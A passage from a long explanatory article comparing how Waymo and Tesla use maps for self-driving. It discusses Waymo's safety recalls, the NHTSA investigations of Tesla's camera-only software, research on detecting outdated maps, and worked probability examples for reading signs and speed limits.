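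Karpathy's example of stop signs hidden by leaves shows the difference from Waymo. Tesla collected a few images of such signs, trained a program to recognise more of them, had its customers' cars search for others, and added the results to its training data. This was meant to teach the software to recognise a half-hidden stop sign at any corner, whereas Waymo's map would record that a particular corner has a stop sign behind a bush. Tesla's method couldn't help where the leaves covered the sign completely.

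### One network for the whole drive

Until 2023 the neural networks in Tesla's city driving software mainly produced a description of the scene, and hand-written code used that description to choose a path. Version 12 of Full Self-Driving, which reached customers widely in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of that code with a single network that turns camera video into driving commands. Tesla trained it on millions of video clips, using the path the human driver took as the right answer.

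Elluswamy has explained the change with the example of a large puddle. A car can drive through it or steer round it into the oncoming lane, and the better choice depends on how deep the puddle looks and how far ahead the other lane is clear. If one program passes only lanes and objects to another, the second lacks much of the information it needs to decide.

The change also altered how the car could use a map. The network no longer has to produce a set of lanes before planning can begin, so an HD map can't simply replace the detected lanes. A map can only be one more input, much as in Waymo's newer models. Tesla's network can still produce explicit lanes and objects for engineers to inspect. Tesla would need those outputs, or a map, for any separate check like the one Waymo's validation layer does.

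### What the navigation map still supplies

According to Elluswamy in 2025, the network receives the camera video, the car's movement, sound, a navigation map and the route for the next few miles. Without the route, it would have no basis for choosing one exit from a junction over another. A version released in October 2025 moved some of the routing into the network so that the car could respond to a blocked road or a detour that its cameras detected.

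Tesla gets most of its map from Google in most countries and from Baidu in China, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Navigation Maps*. The car stores street data on board and downloads regional updates of several gigabytes over Wi-Fi, but it fetches routes and traffic when needed, according to Cristovao, in *Tesla to update navigationa maps soon [now live]*. When the driver sets a destination, the car downloads extra map data for the areas along the route, and some of that data comes from other Teslas, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla fetches additional map data when you use the navigation system*.

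The map provides the route, approximate speed limits, and hints about lanes and the destination. To use most of this, the car needs to know only which road it is on, or at most which lane. Tesla's cars use their cameras to find their position within the lane, which takes much more precision, so the design relies little on the map for localisation and heavily on live detection.

### Why this suited Tesla

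By the third quarter of 2026, Tesla had reportedly delivered more than 10 million cars and had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised Full Self-Driving software, 67 per cent more than a year earlier. The software was also available in nine EU countries. With Waymo's approach, Tesla would have to survey each new country before any customer could use the software there.

The cost of sensors also mattered, although it affects the choice of lidar more directly than the choice of maps. Tesla delivered 486,532 cars in that quarter and made an operating profit of $718 million. If extra sensors cost $10,000 a car, the figure used for Waymo's taxis above, they would have added about $4.9 billion in costs, nearly seven times the profit. This argument has weakened because the cheapest lidars for cars now cost a few hundred dollars. At $500 a car, they would have added $243 million, about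 a third of the profit. That is still a lot for a company whose profit had fallen by 56 per cent in a year.

Tesla could sell software that was sometimes wrong about lanes because a supervising driver was there to correct it, and its engineers could learn from each correction where the software had failed.

In 2025 Elluswamy said Tesla's fleet could record 500 years of driving every day. Most of it is dull, and Karpathy compared finding the useful parts to finding a needle in a haystack. But with recordings of so many junctions, Tesla has reason to expect its network to learn what junctions are like in general. Waymo, which for most of its history had a few hundred cars in one city, had more to gain from mapping each junction.

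These reasons explain why map-light driving was a sensible product to sell to car owners, but they don't show that it is safe without a supervisor. Tesla's driverless taxis raise that safety question again.

### Preparing a city for driverless taxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in its own taxis in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla's admirers and critics disagree about whether the company made any local preparations. It might have needed few if its software really treated every junction as new.

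Tesla is known to have had employees drive test cars around Austin for months before the launch. In May 2025 Musk told CNBC that the taxis would stay within a set area and would avoid any junction that Tesla wasn't highly confident they could handle. A list of junctions to avoid is stored knowledge of particular places, though it doesn't require lane geometry or precise localisation.

People have also photographed Tesla test cars with lidar on the roof in several cities. Tesla has long used lidar on such cars to check its cameras' distance estimates, and nobody can tell from a photograph whether a car is doing that or surveying the streets. Apparently, Tesla has never said it makes a centimetre-accurate map of a city before launching there, and nobody has shown publicly that it does.

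The speed of Tesla's expansion doesn't show whether it surveyed the roads first, either. Its service area in Houston, about 250 square miles, would contain about 5,000 miles of road if it has 20 miles of road per square mile. Ten cars could drive all of it twice in each direction in three weeks, so the launch dates would look the same whether or not Tesla had surveyed it.

Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla plans to let customers' own cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi areas, where they would join the fleet. HD map coverage doesn't explain this limit, since the cars don't use HD maps. Permits and the need for staff who can reach stranded cars could be part of the reason, but the most likely one is that Tesla wants evidence from local driving before it removes the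 supervisor. If so, its approach is close to Waymo's practice of validating one city at a time, which suggests that doing without HD maps hasn't freed Tesla from working city by city.

### The announcement of October 2026

On Tesla's earnings call on 21 October 2026, a shareholder asked why the company still relied on other firms' maps when mapping "continues to be a problem" for Full Self-Driving. Elluswamy, now vice-president for AI, agreed and said Tesla was building its own. He described an AI-based system for mapping and navigation that would learn from the whole fleet and from each driver's habits, and respond to spoken requests for a different route.

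The maps are due to arrive with version 15 of Full Self-Driving. Musk has said this version will have a much larger network, and Tesla North's *Tesla FSD v15* (2026) reports a tenfold increase. The new maps will first handle the beginning and end of trips, then take over navigation, parking and arrival in the following months. Pplware's *Tesla prepara os seus próprios mapas para melhorar a navegação* (2026) notes that this is a plan and that not all of its functions have a firm date.

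Starting with the two ends of a trip makes sense because navigation maps are weakest there. They may place an address in the middle of a building and leave out the driveway, the gate and the rows of a car park. Tesla's summer 2026 update had already begun to account for personal habits by favouring routes the driver had taken before.

Many of the other details are reporters' predictions. IT之家 expects the cars to record travel speeds, stop signs, traffic lights and car parks automatically, and perhaps potholes, exits with a blocked view and dangerous junctions. Aymeric (2026), in *Tesla veut se passer de Google Maps*, imagines continuously updated speed limits and car parks mapped space by space. As far as reports of the call show, Elluswamy didn't promise any of these features.

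A fleet would help with speed limits because the map could combine many cars' readings of the same sign. Suppose each car reads a sign correctly 95 per cent of the time and the cars' mistakes are independent. If 11 cars pass and the map takes the majority reading, the result is wrong for only about one sign in 170,000. The mistakes won't be fully independent, because a branch in front of the sign will block the view of all 11 cars. But the map would remove the occasional misreadings, and it would give the 12th car the limit even if a lorry hid the sign from that car.

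### Does this make Tesla's approach the same as Waymo's?

Lambert thinks both companies' fleets now do the same job, mapping the roads to give the software information it can't reliably work out for itself. Tesla's supporters reply that Waymo makes HD maps with lidar. Lambert writes that if they mean only that Tesla's maps are less precise and serve different purposes, they don't have an argument.

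They have a better one than he allows. The table compares the two companies on the four jobs of a map.

| Job | Waymo | Tesla before the new maps | Tesla's announced maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the route | Its own map | Google's or Baidu's data, Tesla's routing | Its own map, the driver's habits |
| Finding the car's place in its lane | Lidar matched to the HD map | Lane lines seen by cameras | No change announced |
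| Expecting signs, limits and lanes | HD map | Rough limits, lane hints | Speed limits, parking, perhaps signs |
| Checking for map changes | Live sensors compared with the map | Little to compare | Necessary, but not explained |

The second row matters most for safety. If Waymo's map shows a lane a metre too far left and the software trusts it, the car may drive a metre too far left. A wrong speed limit can also be dangerous, because it makes a Tesla drive too fast or too slowly, but it doesn't put the car in the wrong place. Tesla's uses of maps also require far less precise positioning. A car only needs to know which road it is on to look up a speed limit, and once a map has directed it to the right row of parking spaces, it can steer into one by the painted lines.

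Lambert is right about Musk's own case against maps, though. Musk argued that a car which relies on stored information will fail when the world changes. His argument didn't depend on centimetre accuracy or lidar, so it applies to a stored speed limit as much as to a stored lane. If a road crew puts up a temporary 25 mph sign on a road mapped at 45, Tesla's software will have to choose between the map and its cameras, just as Waymo's does, and Elluswamy didn't explain how it will choose.

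## When the road changes or the view is lost

Cars that rely on HD maps can fail when the road no longer matches the map, and map-light cars can fail when their cameras can't see the road. Critics such as Elon Musk call cars that depend on HD maps brittle, because a change to the road could make them fail. The best public evidence on these problems is in the files of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. A company that finds a safety defect in its cars must report a recall to NHTSA, even if the remedy is only a software update, and Waymo has done so several times. NHTSA is investigating Tesla over crashes in glare, fog and dust.

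### The pole in the Phoenix alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger in Phoenix drove through an alley lined on both sides with wooden telephone poles. The poles stood at road level rather than on a kerb, according to The Robot Report, and yellow lines on each side marked the path for vehicles. The car pulled over and hit a pole at 8 mph. Nobody was hurt.

In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 cars, the company lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

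- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The car's perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole lay in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score. The score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so that a car can drive over a paper bag but avoid a bollard. If so, the sensors had detected the pole, but the software misjudged the harm of hitting it.

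The map contributed by leaving out the hard edge, which would probably have kept the car off the strip around the pole, whatever score the software gave the pole. But the map doesn't seem to have been out of date. Waymo doesn't suggest that the pole was new, and it describes the correction as making the map meet its own specifications near poles, so the edge should have been there from the start.

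Since all four conditions were necessary, correcting either the map or the damage score would have prevented the crash. Waymo corrected both. It started changing the map on the day of the crash, and by 6 June every car had the new version. It sent the software update correcting the damage score to all the cars between 29 May and 3 June.

A post on a road-safety blog, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suggests why testing missed the problem. The car could probably have driven safely down the middle of the alley, and the danger arose only when it pulled over into a space that looked safe on the map. Suppose one pullover in 100 is beside a pole that stands inside the road, one such pole in 20 has no edge on the map, and the software underrates one pole in 50. If these are independent, all three coincide once in 100,000 pullovers. Test drivers could easily miss that, while a large taxi fleet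 would encounter it regularly. Waymo's report doesn't explain how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing, a question the post also raises.

### Gates, school buses, floods and road works

Waymo's next recall on obstacles concerned collisions with gates and chains across the road. NHTSA had asked about seven between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last in December 2024. Nobody was hurt. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 cars, Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the objects. The remedy was a software update, and Waymo doesn't mention the map. A map could record that a gate exists, but the car would still have to detect whether it is shut.

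In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that sometimes let a car continue past a school bus while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still extended (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). The cars had stopped or were stopping, so they had evidently detected the bus, and the fault was in the decision to move again.

Flooding produced a similar mistake. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because on faster roads they might slow for such water without stopping, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Neither the map nor the detection was at fault. On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather rules and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding while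 it worked on a permanent fix.

Of these cases, the failures at freeway road works come closest to what critics of HD maps predict. On 11 April 2026 one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more cars did something similar. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began updating the software on 16 June, and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The recall covered 3,871 cars (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)).

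In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The update improves recognition of construction zones, ranks them above other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures in advance.

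Waymo doesn't name the map as a cause here either, though its map presumably still showed the ramps and lanes as open. An ordinary navigation map without the closure would also have sent a car up the ramp, and that car would have needed to read the same signs.

These events also expose a weakness in Waymo's update loop, in which the first car to detect a change alerts the others. If the first car to pass the signs doesn't recognise them, it doesn't alert the next one.

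| Recall | What the cars did | Where the fault lay | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Hit a pole in an alley | Map and live detection | Software and map |
| May 2025 | Hit gates and chains | Live detection or the response to it | Software |
| December 2025 | Moved off too early near school buses | The car's decision | Software |
| May 2026 | Drove into flood water | The car's decision | Weather limits and map, as an interim remedy |
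| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Live detection, and possibly the car's priorities | Software and operations |

### How often streets change

None of the five recalls involves a car that followed an old lane line after a crew had painted a new one. One possible reason is that permanent changes of this kind are rare at any given spot. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, measured how rare, using recordings from the test cars of Argo AI, a self-driving company that has since closed. (John Lambert is a computer-vision researcher, not the journalist who covers Tesla.)

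Researchers divided city streets into squares 30 metres on a side and counted those where the lane layout or a crosswalk changed within five months. Out of every 1,000 squares, 6.8 changed in Pittsburgh, 5.6 in Detroit, 4.6 in Washington, 3.8 in Miami, 0.9 in Austin and 0.7 in Palo Alto. The counts exclude highways and squares that the study's cars had visited fewer than five times.

A service area with 1,000 miles of road would contain about 54,000 such squares. At Pittsburgh's rate, about 365 of them would change in five months, or more than two a day. At Palo Alto's rate, 38 would change, or one every four days. The number of separate paint jobs would be smaller, because one repainted road can run through many squares.

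Lambert and Hays also calculated that a car met a change missing from its map once in every 18,124 times it entered a square, or about once in 340 miles. At that rate, a taxi covering 170 miles a day would enter an outdated square about every other day. A company that corrected its maps faster than Argo did would have fewer such encounters.

Lambert and Hays warn that a car that treats its map as certain can make "confident but incorrect assumptions" about a street that has changed. They counted only permanent changes, though cones, barriers and temporary lanes are much more common in cities. They argue that live detection should handle these, but Waymo's cars failed to do so on freeways.

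### Whether software notices the change

Lambert and Hays then tested whether a neural network could detect that a map was out of date. Their dataset has 1,043 recordings from six cities, averaging 54 seconds each. The map was correct in the 799 recordings used for training. The other 244 were used for validation and testing, and most of them contain a real change that three rounds of human reviewers had identified, confirmed and described.

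Real changes were too scarce to train on, so the researchers simulated them by editing correct maps. They deleted or added crosswalks, removed lane markings, changed their colour, swapped solid lines for dashed ones, and added bicycle lanes. The network received the front camera's image and a picture of the map drawn from the same viewpoint, and was trained to detect whether the two matched. Some versions also received an image in which another program had labelled the road, lane markings and crosswalks. The software used lidar measurements to leave out map features hidden behind objects such as parked vans, because a hidden crosswalk would otherwise have looked like one that had been removed.

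The score averages the percentage of changed scenes that the network recognised as changed and the percentage of unchanged scenes that it recognised as unchanged. Guessing gives a score of 50.

| Network | Score on made-up changes | Score on real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Front view: camera, labels and map | 84 | 72 |
| The same, with labels or map randomly withheld in training | 84 | 73 |
| View from above: cameras, labels and map | 91 | 67 |
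| Front view: map only | 84 | 54 |

The front-view scores on real changes count only changes that the front camera could see, so they look slightly better than they should beside the score for the view from above. The network in the last row receives only the map and no information about the actual street, yet it scored 84 on the made-up changes. It had learned to recognise edited maps, for example from asymmetries that real streets seldom have. On real changes it did little better than guessing. High scores on made-up changes are therefore poor evidence that software can detect real ones.

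Even the best network would be of little use alone. It caught 72 per cent of the changed scenes and correctly classified about 74 per cent of the unchanged ones. In a million entries into squares, about 55 would be into changed ones, and at these rates the network would flag about 40 of them. It would also flag about 260,000 unchanged squares, so only one alert in 6,500 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, it would have to classify 99.996 per cent of unchanged squares correctly.

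Combining several passes helps, but even if the network took a majority vote over 11 passes and its mistakes were independent, it would still raise a false alert at about 4 per cent of unchanged squares. Only one alert in about 800 would be real. Lambert and Hays accept that their models are far from accurate enough to use in a car.

Newer published results on this dataset are not much better. *RTMap* (2025) describes a camera-based network that simultaneously builds a map, locates the car on it and looks for changes. On added and deleted crosswalks, the network scored 57.4, compared with 54.1 for the original method in the same test. It detected 49 per cent of the changes and wrongly flagged 34 per cent of the unchanged scenes. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the tests differ.

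*RTMap* shows that detecting changes also matters for localisation. When the network learned to recognise map features that no longer exist and ignored them in its matching, its average sideways error fell from 16 to 12.5 centimetres. A moved lane line can therefore mislead a camera-based system, as it can Stanford's laser filter.

Waymo's cars should do much better than these research models because they have lidar, revisit the same roads often and have people to check doubtful cases, but how much better is unknown.

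### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

The main federal investigation of Tesla's software concerns crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with Full Self-Driving on. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

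On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall request. By then the case included nine crashes, with one death and one injury (NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026)). It had grown to cover 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA was looking at six more recent incidents that might be related.

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and introduced software that was supposed to detect when camera visibility was too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA is concerned that this warning system fails. In the crashes it reviewed, the software either didn't detect ordinary conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead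 or never detected it.

Glare and fog take information away in different ways. Glare can fill part of a camera's sensor with so much light that it records nothing else there. Fog scatters light, so contrast falls with distance:

$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-3d/V}$$

Here $C_0$ is the contrast between an object and its background close up, $d$ is the distance to the object, and $V$ is the visibility, which is the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. If the visibility is 100 metres, a dark lorry 50 metres away keeps 22 per cent of its contrast.

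The timing of the warning matters because the design depends on the driver. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second. A driver who needs two and a half seconds to react and then brakes hard will travel about 134 metres before stopping. A warning about a stopped lorry therefore has to come at least four and a half seconds before the car would reach it.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also believes that crashes may have gone unreported, because Tesla said gaps in its data prevented it from identifying them consistently.

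In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information (NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026)). It asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considered especially relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. It also asked about public statements, including Musk's post that the software "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to step in.

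Tesla's replies were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the requests to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The agency doesn't appear to have announced an outcome since then.

### Would a map have helped?

An HD map would probably not have prevented the crashes in which the software missed a vehicle ahead, because maps don't show vehicles. It wouldn't have shown the pedestrian either. Radar might have helped in fog, and lidar in glare, but fog weakens lidar's pulses in both directions. The investigation therefore provides evidence about relying on cameras alone and about warning the driver, but little about Tesla's choice of maps.

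A map can help a car know where the road runs when it doesn't have a clear view. *ReSMap* (2026) describes a network that draws lane lines, kerbs and crosswalks from the car's cameras and a satellite picture of the same place. In one test, on American streets that the network hadn't seen in training, the researchers switched off all seven cameras. The network still scored 46.9 out of 100, while one that used only cameras fell to 0.2. The satellite pictures came from Google Maps and were several years older or newer than the recordings, so even rough and dated information about the road was useful.

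A real car wouldn't keep driving if all its cameras went dark, but it might need to find the side of the road. The satellite picture would show where the lane goes but not a lorry stopped in it, which is what Tesla's software missed.

### Wrong-way driving and railway crossings

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a second federal investigation, into 58 incidents in which Teslas using Full Self-Driving broke traffic laws, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. Some of the cars ran red lights, which the next section covers, and others drove against the direction of travel. An HD map stores the direction of every lane, so it could have helped the software reject a path into oncoming traffic. Such mistakes would still be possible with an HD map, but a car without one has to work out the direction from paint, signs and other vehicles.

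NHTSA is also examining how the software behaves near railway crossings. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal and others had called for an investigation because near-collisions there were increasing. Crossings seldom move, so even a navigation map can record where they are, but the car must detect an approaching train or a closing barrier in real time.

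Neither NHTSA investigation is specifically about faded markings or altered lane layouts, so neither shows how often those mislead Tesla's software. Most such errors would never reach the agency, because a supervising driver corrects them before anything happens.

The public record is also uneven in how the two companies explain failures. Waymo briefly describes the conditions of each failure in its recall reports. Tesla redacted the reasons in its reports on two fatal crashes in which its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*.

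### One place or many

An outdated map misleads cars in one place until someone corrects it, but a weakness in live detection can cause trouble wherever the same conditions occur.

Suppose a crew repaints a junction, 100 Waymo cars a day pass through it, and the map stays wrong for two days. If the software wrongly follows the map instead of its sensors on one pass in 1,000, the expected number of mistakes is 100 × 2 ÷ 1,000, or 0.2. No more of these mistakes are expected once the map is updated. Correcting the map in one day would halve the total to 0.1.

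Now suppose a million Teslas each drive 30 miles a day, one mile in 1,000 has blinding glare, and the software misses a stopped vehicle in one of every 100,000 of those glare miles. That gives 0.3 mistakes a day, or about 110 a year, spread over the whole country. Corrections at individual places don't reduce these mistakes, which continue until the software or the sensors improve. A driver who is watching the road will catch some of them, if the car warns them in time or they can see the hazard.

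The recalls complicate this contrast because a mapping error can be repeated in many places. If people or programs leave out the hard edge near one pole in an alley, they have probably left it out near others, and Waymo's two-week map update covered more than the one alley. Cities also keep changing. At Pittsburgh's rate, the imaginary fleet above would make about 70 mistakes in five months across 1,000 miles of road, if 100 cars a day passed every changed square.

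A failure of live detection can also repeat quickly at one site, as seems to have happened when seven cars entered closed freeway lanes in a single day. All of Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same.

Waymo can respond to either kind of failure by keeping its cars away from the affected roads, as it did with flood-prone roads and freeways. It can do this because it owns the fleet and decides where the cars go. A detailed map makes it easier to close a particular road, but a company could also mark the closure on a navigation map.

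### Are HD maps brittle?

These records don't support the strong claim that a car with an HD map fails when the road changes. By the Argo figures, a taxi would meet an outdated square every few days, and if the car failed each time, passengers and regulators would notice. Waymo names the map as part of the cause in only one of the five recalls, and that map was missing a line it should have had all along.

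The absence of recalls over outdated maps is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Waymo can correct a wrong lane in an ordinary map update without reporting a defect, and a car that hesitates or takes a detour because of a wrong map does not appear in NHTSA's files. The reports are also short, and some list no cause.

The claim holds up better in a weaker form, which is that a car with an HD map needs live detection good enough to override the map, and sometimes the detection isn't good enough. The freeway closures show this most clearly. But they are weak evidence for Musk's alternative, because a car without an HD map has to recognise the same signs and cones, and has less information to fall back on when glare or fog hides them.

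## Reading signs and traffic lights with and without a map

Most stop signs, traffic lights and speed limits stay in place for years, so a mapmaker can record them in advance, but cones and closure signs can appear overnight. To obey a sign or signal, the car has to find it, read it, and decide whether it applies to the lane the car is in. An HD map helps most with finding and deciding.

| | Finding it | Reading it | Deciding whether it applies |
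|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | A map can store its position | It always means the same thing | A map can store which approach it controls |
| Traffic light | A map can store its position | Only a live view shows the colour | A map can store which lanes each light controls |
| Speed limit sign | A map can store its position | A map can store the number, unless it varies | A map can store where the limit starts and ends |
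| Stop arm on a school bus | Live detection only, because the bus moves | Only a live view shows whether the arm is out | A map can store whether a median separates the car from the bus |

### Google's map of traffic lights

Google's self-driving project was already mapping traffic lights in its first years. *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (Fairfield and Urmson, 2011) describes how Google's software mapped the 3D positions of lights automatically, then used the map to predict where each light would appear in the camera's image. The map also recorded what each light controls. By then the project had mapped more than 4,000 lights.

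The prediction greatly reduces the area the software has to search. Suppose a light hangs 100 metres ahead, and the car's estimated position is 10 centimetres off and its heading half a degree off. The light will appear about a metre from where the map puts it, so the software can limit its search to a box two metres across. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide and 40 degrees high, the box covers about one part in 1,800 of the image.

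Searching a smaller area also produces fewer false alarms. Software that checks 100,000 patches of each image for a light and is wrong about one patch in a million would report a false light in about one image in ten, or about one a second at ten images a second. If it searched only the box, it would report one about every half hour.

This method needs an accurate pose. If the heading were wrong by two degrees, the light would appear 3.5 metres to the side, about the width of a lane. The software could then mistake the turning lane's green arrow for the light that controls the lane going straight on. In *Exploiting 3D Semantic Scene Priors for Online Traffic Light Interpretation*, Barnes, Maddern and Posner (2015) wrote that earlier systems had either depended on expensive mapping and localisation or searched the whole image and accepted more false detections. Their method combines the two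 approaches, using a 3D description of the scene to estimate how likely a light is to appear in each part of the image.

Software that looks for traffic lights only where the map shows them would miss one that the city installed last week. The software must therefore search the rest of the image too, with a set threshold of evidence for accepting a light or sign that the map lacks.

### A stop sign the camera misses

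A calculation with assumed numbers shows what a map adds. Thirty per cent of approaches to junctions have a stop sign. A camera detects 95 per cent of these signs and reports a sign at 1 per cent of the approaches that have none.

Suppose a car with no map of signs makes 1,000 approaches, 300 of which have a sign. Its camera misses 15 of those signs and correctly detects nothing at 693 of the other 700 approaches. The camera therefore detects nothing at 708 approaches, and 15 of them, or about 2 per cent, have a sign.

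Now suppose the map shows a sign, and the map is right 99 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such approaches, 990 have a sign, and the camera misses about 50 of them. The other 10 have no sign, and the camera reports nothing at nearly all of them. So when the camera reports nothing, a sign is there in about 50 of 60 cases, or 83 per cent, and the car should stop even though its camera hasn't detected the sign.

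It is quicker to do this with odds, meaning the chance that a sign is there divided by the chance that it isn't:

$$\text{odds after looking}=\text{odds before looking}\times\frac{P(\text{what the camera reports}\mid\text{sign})}{P(\text{what the camera reports}\mid\text{no sign})}$$

Detecting a sign or light multiplies the odds that one is there by 0.95/0.01, or 95. Detecting nothing multiplies them by 0.05/0.99, or about one twentieth. Any information from the map is included in the odds before the car looks.

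| Chance that a stop sign is there | No map | Map shows a sign | Map shows no sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detects a sign | 98% | 99.99% | 49% |
| Camera detects nothing | 2% | 83% | 0.05% |

An outdated map delays the car's recognition of a newly installed stop sign but doesn't prevent it. Without a map, the car would put the probability that the sign is there at 98 per cent after the first detection. With a map that shows no sign, the odds start at 1 to 99, and one detection raises them only to 95 to 99, or 49 per cent. A second, independent detection raises them to 9,025 to 99, or 99 per cent.

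How long the delay lasts depends on how far the software trusts the map.

| Trust in the map | Map shows a sign, camera detects nothing | Map shows no sign, camera detects one | The same, after a second independent detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 83% | 49% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 9% | 90% |

Trusting the map more helps the car obey signs that are hidden from view, but makes it slower to accept new ones. The software should trust a sign stored on the map more than the absence of one, because road crews put up temporary stop signs, for example when a signal breaks down, more readily than they remove permanent ones.

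If driving through a stop sign is 50 times as bad as stopping for nothing, a car should stop whenever the chance of a sign is above about 2 per cent, so it doesn't need to be 99 per cent sure. At 49 per cent it should stop. A car without a map, whose camera has detected nothing, is right at the threshold and would have reason to stop at every junction. With a map that shows no sign, the chance is 0.05 per cent and the car can drive on.

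### Forty images of the same branch

At 50 km/h, a real car with a camera that takes ten images a second captures about 43 images in the last 60 metres before a junction. If each image were an independent test, the first second of images would be enough to read a sign or traffic light, with or without a map.

Successive images are far from independent, though. A branch that hides the sign in one image still hides it a tenth of a second later, and false alarms can last as well. If half of them come from something that stays in view, such as a stop sign printed on an advertisement, a second detection is much weaker evidence. Where the map shows no sign, it raises the chance that one is there from 49 to about 65 per cent, instead of 99, and further detections would hardly raise it.

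When a car is unsure about a sign, a different kind of evidence helps more than another similar image. Moving closer may bring the sign into view from behind a branch. Lidar can confirm a sign because sign faces reflect laser light strongly, while a picture of one on a poster usually doesn't. A stop line on the road, or a car that stops ahead, also suggests a stop sign. A map helps because whoever recorded the sign saw it on another day, perhaps before the branch grew or when no lorry was parked in front of it.

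Reading a sign is the easy step if the picture is good. On a German benchmark with more than 50,000 pictures of 43 kinds of sign, a group of neural networks identified 99.5 per cent correctly in 2011, compared with 98.8 per cent for people. But the benchmark's makers had cropped each picture to the sign, so the test didn't measure whether the networks could find a sign or tell whether it applied to the car.

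Neither Waymo nor Tesla appears to publish how often its cars miss or misread signs on the road, so much of the public evidence comes from crashes and complaints, which are hard to interpret. In July 2025 a Tesla Model 3 drove through a stop sign in New Jersey and killed the driver of another car. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on. Public records don't show whether the system was Full Self-Driving or basic Autopilot, which only keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. If it was Autopilot, the crash is not evidence of how well Tesla's software detects signs.

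### Speed limits

A stop sign applies at one point, but a speed limit still applies long after its sign is out of view. A car that pulls out of a side street may drive a kilometre before it passes a speed limit sign. Until then, it has to get the limit from a map or from its memory of the last sign it passed, either of which can be wrong.

Speed limits are among the most common complaints about Tesla's driving software, according to Lambert. The cars get limits from both the navigation map and the signs their cameras read, and the two can disagree.

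School zones are hard because the lower limit often applies only at certain hours or while a beacon flashes. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's driverless taxis speed through active school zones. The evidence is thin so far. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, counts three social media videos in the petition and four incidents in the agency's tally, with no crashes. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. A map could store where the zone begins and its usual hours, which would help a car that missed the sign, but the car would still have to detect whether the beacon is flashing, and the map couldn't show whether the school has closed for the day.

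Since July 2024, the European Union has required every new car sold there to have intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and warns the driver or reduces power when the car exceeds it. The law lets carmakers take the limit from cameras, map data or both.

The camera and the map each cover gaps in the other. A camera can read a temporary limit at road works or a changing number on an overhead gantry, which a stored map may lack. A map can supply limits that no sign spells out, such as the 50 km/h limit in Germany that starts at the sign with a town's name, which has no number on it. A map can also help the car ignore numbers that aren't meant for it, such as the maximum-speed sticker on the back of a lorry.

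Deciding whether a sign applies can be harder than reading it, as this example shows, again with assumed numbers. A car's camera reads a 60 sign on a motorway where the map gives a limit of 100 km/h. The map is wrong on 5 per cent of stretches, and on half of those the true limit is 60. The camera reads a 60 sign correctly 95 per cent of the time. When the limit is still 100, it misreads a sign as 60 in 1 per cent of cases.

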